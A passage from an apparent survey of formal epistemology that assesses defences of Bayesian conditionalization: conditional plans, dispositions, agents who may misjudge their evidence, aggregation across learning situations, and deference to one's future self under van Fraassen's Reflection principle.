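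Their most general models could include them. For each plan, these models assign a probability to every combination of a state and the credences that might result from trying to carry out the plan. The definition does not require the states to have the same probabilities under every plan. If these probabilities varied, the best plan would be the one with the lowest act-sensitive penalty after allowing for the chance of failure.

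Such a model wouldn't rescue conditionalization in Pet 3. Suppose the friend tries to become certain of red but sometimes stalls at a credence of 0.7, which the parent treats as neutral. In those cases the parent tosses a coin, and the friend's expected penalty is 0.2² + 0.25 = 0.29. A friend who reliably stays at 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25. Trying to be certain is therefore the better plan unless it fails more than about 86 per cent of the time.

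## Conditional plans and dispositions as defences of conditionalization

In Pet 3, the parent picks whichever salamander the friend believes she will pick. Becoming certain that she will pick the red one usually looks like a better plan than conditionalizing, whether we judge plans by the results of carrying them out or of trying to. Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, defends conditionalization by ranking plans in another way. Horowitz defends it, but not as a plan.

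### Ranking a plan given its condition

A conditional plan pairs a condition with an act, such as bringing an umbrella if it rains. The act can also be adopting a set of credences. Conditional plans whose conditions form a partition together make up an unconditional plan, such as bringing an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it doesn't.

Greaves and Wallace compared unconditional plans. Zendejas Medina wants to compare conditional plans one at a time, because the propositions a person might learn can overlap. Suppose you are about to open your eyes. If you see a real hand, you will learn that you have a hand, but if a demon is deceiving you, you will learn only that you seem to see one. You seem to see a hand in both cases, so the two propositions overlap and don't form a partition.

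The ranking depends on a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. If an umbrella is at least as good as a raincoat when it rains, and sunglasses are at least as good as a cap when it doesn't, then the plan that combines the umbrella and the sunglasses is at least as good as the plan that combines the raincoat and the cap. Suppose also that a person ranks unconditional plans by expected value, and that she thinks act A is at least as good as act B given E. Combine each with doing A if E is false. The first combination must then be at least as good as the second. The two have the same expected value over the states where E is false, so those terms cancel. Dividing what remains by c(E) gives

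the sum, over the states s in E, of c(s | E) × (value of A at s)
≥ the sum, over the states s in E, of c(s | E) × (value of B at s)

So she should rank plans for E by their expected value conditional on E. If the acts are credence functions and their value is their accuracy on a strictly proper measure, the best plan for E is to adopt c(· | E). This supports ordinary conditionalization even when E could be true without the person learning it. Schoenfield's theorem supported Conditionalization* in such cases because it compared plans for *learning* E.

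### When a person has to stick to a plan

We also need a reason to carry out the best plan after learning the evidence. The omniscient plan is better than conditionalizing, but nobody is required to carry it out. Zendejas Medina calls a plan admissible if its condition is of the right kind to create such a requirement, meaning that a rational person who has learned her evidence will carry out the best feasible plan with that condition. On this proposal, the condition must be exactly what she has learned.

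An example from poker supports this. Before the next card is dealt, a player decides that she should raise if she has the best hand. The card gives her the best hand, but she can't see the other hands, and the way her opponents are playing suggests that hers is worse. Raising was the best plan for this situation, but she doesn't have to raise, because she hasn't learned that she is in it. Similarly, the demon's victim has learned that she seems to see a hand, but not that this is all she has learned, so she doesn't have to carry out a plan with that condition.

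A conditional plan can also stop binding you when you learn more than its condition. If you planned to sell a lottery ticket if someone offered you $100, and then learn both that someone has and that the ticket has won, you may reconsider. But if you planned to wear a raincoat if it rained, learning that it is raining doesn't justify taking an umbrella instead. Zendejas Medina has no further argument for someone who doubts that plans bind us even when we learn only their condition, but the raincoat example is persuasive.

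The same ideas yield an argument about betting rather than accuracy. Suppose a person's credence in H given E is 0.6, but on learning E she moves to 0.8. Somebody offers her a ticket for 80p that pays £1 if H is true. Before she learned E, a plan to buy the ticket had an expected loss of 20p given E, so she preferred a plan to decline. Now she thinks 80p is a fair price and no longer prefers declining, although she has learned only that the condition of her plan holds.

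### What the ranking recommends in Pet 3

The condition is that the pet is a salamander. If the friend's credence in red given this condition is 0.5, the best plan for the condition is to have a credence of 0.5 in red. The plan is admissible because the friend learns exactly that the pet is a salamander. The friend should therefore have a credence of 0.5, which is the verdict Horowitz found intuitive.

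But the derivation above used the same weights c(s) for both acts, so it assumed act-state independence, which fails here. If we instead divided the possibilities according to what the parent would do in response to each belief, certainty of red would have no penalty in any state where the pet is a salamander, and the same derivation would rank it first. We have to divide the possibilities in a similar way for practical plans, such as turning on the oven.

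The argument about tickets has the same gap. The friend expects to lose 50p by paying £1 for a ticket on red, but a friend who became certain of red would get the £1 back. Zendejas Medina's ranking therefore favours 0.5 only if we already think a credence should be scored at states where nobody would have it. Konek and Levinstein think it should, but the argument gives no new reason to agree with them.

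Admissibility helps more with a friend whose credence in red given "salamander" is 0.75. This friend should adopt 0.75 on hearing the news, but after noticing that credence, the friend can work out that the chance of red is either 0.5 or 1. Like the owner of the winning ticket, the friend has then learned more than the plan's condition and is free to revise the credence. So a credence can be the right response to the news even if the friend can't keep it after noticing it.

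### Connie, Donnie and Super-Connie

Horowitz suggests defending the disposition to conditionalize instead of the plan to do so. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way. Unlike a plan, it needn't look good in advance to the person who has it, so we can assess it from outside that person's perspective, by whatever standard suits our theory.

Connie and Donnie are both confident that the pet is green if it is a lizard. When they learn that it is a lizard, Connie is disposed to become confident that it is green, and Donnie to become confident that it is blue. Connie's disposition is better because it leads to beliefs that are accurate by her own lights, given what she has learned.

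Super-Connie is disposed to follow Conditionalization***, so she conditions on more than she learned. Horowitz accepts that Super-Connie will be more accurate than Connie. The reason to prefer Connie's disposition is that rationality isn't omniscience. Learning something triggers the change in a person's beliefs, and we expect her to respond only to what she learned.

This is a good reason to stop where Connie does in the case of the trainee doctor, because the trainee hasn't learned that she read the scan correctly and so shouldn't take it for granted. It is less clear what this reason rules out in Pet 3. The friend knew how the parent chooses before hearing anything about salamanders, so the friend can become certain of red without relying on any fact the friend hasn't learned.

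Horowitz could reply that certainty of red isn't accurate from the friend's point of view, since the friend's credence in red given "salamander" was only 0.5. But the friend also knows that certainty would turn out to be right. An outside observer would agree on both points, so moving to the third person doesn't settle which of these facts should count.

Zendejas Medina offers a reason that does apply to Pet 3. An update rule should help to explain what it is to believe what one's evidence supports, and whether E supports H depends on how E itself, rather than the learning of E, is related to H. "It is raining" doesn't support "I have evidence about the weather", although having evidence that it is raining guarantees that the second claim is true. Similarly, the news that the pet is a salamander doesn't favour red over spotted, whatever the friend's reaction to the news might bring about.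 This is a principled reason to set aside the effects of learning E, but it relies on evidential support rather than accuracy, much as Carr's defence of staying unsure does.

Horowitz says this dispositional view is very similar to Zendejas Medina's but disagrees on two points. The first is the requirement that plans be admissible, which would rule out Conditionalization*** because no rational person will actually update that way. Admissibility connects a person's earlier preferences to her later conduct, but Horowitz wants something a person can have at a single time, and so doesn't want to assume a rule about how she should change. Second, Horowitz thinks the poker example works better as a description of the dispositions we expect a rational player to have than as a claim about which plans bind her.

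The other disagreement is about preference. Zendejas Medina holds that the conditional plan we prefer is the plan to conditionalize. Horowitz thinks that we should often prefer to update by Conditionalization***, because we would be more accurate. Both could be right if they mean different things by "prefer". A person can wish she were going to respond as Super-Connie does, and still have no better plan than conditionalizing for the bare condition that the pet is a salamander.

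### People who may misjudge their evidence

Gallow thinks that externalists about evidence should give up conditionalization, because it would let them deliberately deceive themselves. The argument uses an example from Bernhard Salow, in which your credence that you are popular is 1/3. You ask someone who knows whether you are popular to hide a ball under cup 2 if you are, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. They then lift cup 1 or cup 3 to show you that it is empty. If you learn only that the ball isn't under that cup, conditionalizing raises your credence that you are popular to 1/2, whichever cup they lift. Repeating the game raises it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

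Gallow's alternative allows for mistakes. Imagine a screen that displays a number from 1 to 4. You try to press the button with that number, but your hands shake, so you sometimes press a neighbouring one without noticing. Each button gives you a different set of credences. The screen represents what experience teaches you, and the buttons represent your planned responses. The credence in H that button e should give you is

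the sum, over all f, of c(H | experience teaches f) × c(experience teaches f | you press e)

If you press the right button 80 per cent of the time and each neighbouring button 10 per cent of the time, button 2 should give you a credence of 0.8 that the screen displayed 2, and 0.1 for each of 1 and 3. Gallow proves that this rule has the highest expected accuracy among the strategies available to someone who can choose only which button to aim for. The rule becomes Conditionalization* if you are certain that you will never press the wrong button. Zendejas Medina considers this a drawback, because externalists want to say that even someone who never presses the wrong button can be unsure what her evidence is.

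Schultheis appeals to the possibility of similar mistakes to criticise the usual argument that externalists must choose between conditionalization and accuracy. Schoenfield's theorem shows that *following* Conditionalization* has the best expected accuracy. But a person who adopts the rule will follow it only if she correctly identifies her evidence, and externalists deny that she always can. So the theorem doesn't show that she should adopt it.

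Schultheis nevertheless concludes that the choice is real. Her argument uses a rule on which a person conditions both on her evidence being what she takes it to be and on her having identified it correctly. If the person is certain to identify her evidence correctly, adopting this rule is better than adopting conditionalization whenever Conditionalization* would give different credences from conditionalization. The expected penalties change continuously as her chance of being right falls, so the rule must still be better when that chance is slightly below 1.

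We can see this with the twelve-position clock, where a person's evidence leaves open the actual position and its two neighbours. Suppose that her mistakes are never more than one place out and are equally likely in each direction:

| Chance of guessing the position | Schultheis's rule | Conditionalization | Gallow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
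| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

Schultheis's rule makes the agent certain of the position she guesses. It has a lower expected penalty than conditionalization when her chance of guessing correctly is above 2/3, and Schultheis mentions models of the clock in which a chance above 1/2 is enough.

Gallow's rule does at least as well as the others in every row, but Schultheis objects that the argument for rules of this sort assumes a person can't be wrong about her own guess. If she can misjudge her evidence, she can presumably misjudge her guess too. The objection is weaker if the guess is only a device for describing how her credences go wrong, as it was for Isaacs and Russell.

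Zendejas Medina could accept every figure in the table. The person hasn't learned that she guessed correctly, so she doesn't have to carry out a plan conditional on having done so. The remaining dispute is whether a rational person must adopt the rule with the best expected accuracy, or only carry out the best plan for what she has learned.

### Adding up over learning situations

In the game with the cups, you should prefer not to conditionalize if you can choose in advance, because, as in Monty Hall, a credence of 1/3 has a lower expected penalty than a credence of 1/2. Horowitz cites Alexander Meehan and Snow Zhang for a more complicated argument that you should sometimes prefer not to conditionalize.

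In *Bayes Is Back* (2025), Meehan and Zhang accept that in some learning situations conditionalization doesn't have the best expected accuracy. They argue that it could still be the rational rule because we can also judge a rule by its total expected accuracy across different learning situations. They prove that conditionalization has the highest total among rules with a property they call global evidential constancy.

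A simple count shows how such a result is possible. Suppose a rule must respond to E in the same way whatever else one might have learned. Across all the ways of assigning to each state a true proposition for a person to learn there, she learns E equally often in each state where E is true. Her total penalty for responding to E therefore weights those states in proportion to her prior credences, and by strict propriety the best response is c(· | E). In the game with the cups, by contrast, you always learn "not cup 1" if the ball is under cup 3, but only half the time if it is under cup 2.

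This explains what is good about conditionalization as a general policy. But someone who knows she is playing the cups game may wonder why she should care how the policy does elsewhere, just as critics of rule utilitarianism ask why one should keep a useful rule when breaking it would do more good. Adding up over situations also doesn't help with Pet 3, because a friend who always became certain of red on learning "salamander" would be right in every situation where the friend learned this.

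### Deferring to a future self

Horowitz uses the reasoning that made conditionalization look like a bad plan for a different purpose, to work out when we should defer to somebody else's opinion or to our own future opinion. If you defer to your phone about the weather, your credence in rain, given that the phone shows a 70 per cent chance, is 0.7. But you shouldn't defer to it if you can see the rain through the window, because then you have evidence that the forecast isn't based on.

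Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection requires the same deference to one's future self:

c(H | her future credence in H is r) = r

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects counterexamples. In one of them, due to David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that will make you 0.99 sure that you can fly by flapping your arms. You obviously shouldn't be 0.99 sure of it now. Briggs argues that Reflection holds for a person who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence, and that everyone else should correct for the error they expect:

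c(H | her future credence in H is r) = r − D

Here D is the weighted average of r − c(H | she learns E and her future credence in H is r) over everything she might learn. Each E is weighted by the probability that she learns it, given that her future credence in H will be r. The corrected principle follows from the probability calculus.

Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will convince you of whatever he tells you. If he doesn't know, he will guess. Given that you will become certain of heads, the probability of heads is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so D is 0.05.

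Van Fraassen had supported Reflection with a betting argument much like the one for conditionalization, so the counterexamples seemed to threaten both. Briggs distinguishes the two arguments by scoring the bets even at worlds where the person's beliefs would not lead her to place them. If she violates conditionalization, the bets lose her money at every world consistent with what she learns, but if she violates Reflection, they make her money at some worlds where she would have had different beliefs. Briggs concludes that violating conditionalization is incoherent, whereas violating Reflection shows only that the person suspects she will be incoherent later, as she should if she is about to take the drug.

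Horowitz takes Briggs's correction to mean that you should defer to what your future self would believe if they conditionalized. That isn't enough if you can expect conditionalizing to be inaccurate. For example, you might foresee that you will believe something without knowing that you believe it. In Horowitz's view, when you defer, you should take account of everything you expect to be true in the situation where your future self has the belief, including facts your future self won't know.

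### Deference in Leap

Leap is a good test of this view, because Bob's future credence determines his chance of getting across. Suppose he has nothing more to learn and thinks he is equally likely to jump with a credence of 0.9 or 0.1, so his credence in success is now 0.5. If he conditionalized, his credence would stay at 0.5. A future credence of 0.9 is 0.4 higher than that, so correcting for the difference would bring it back to 0.5. But if he is going to jump with a credence of 0.9, his chance of success is 0.9, and he should expect success to that degree.

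Horowitz is therefore right that the effects of a belief matter for deference. Briggs's formula, however, already includes them, because D depends on the future credence as well as the evidence. Briggs points out that the future credence typically makes no difference to H once we have taken account of the evidence, and the two ways of correcting then agree. They come apart when belief affects truth:

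| Case (present credence 0.5) | Future credence | Corrected to what conditionalizing would give | Corrected by Briggs's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Strong help (b = 0.8) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Promotion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The last column shows the chance that each future credence would produce. Bob can defer completely to his future self without expecting that self to conditionalize. An onlooker who learned that Bob was 0.9 sure should defer to him too. But this deference gives neither of them a reason to think Bob *should* be 0.9 sure, since they would defer just as readily if he were going to be 0.1 sure.

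Bob doesn't conditionalize, even though we can represent his change in credence as conditioning. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that we can represent a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors as conditioning if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. Bob's 0.5 is the average of the two credences he might end up with, so we can represent his move to 0.9 as conditioning on the proposition that he ends up at 0.9. But conditionalization, as Zendejas Medina stresses, requires a person to condition on her evidence, and Bob didn't become confident by learning this proposition, because it was his becoming confident that made it true.
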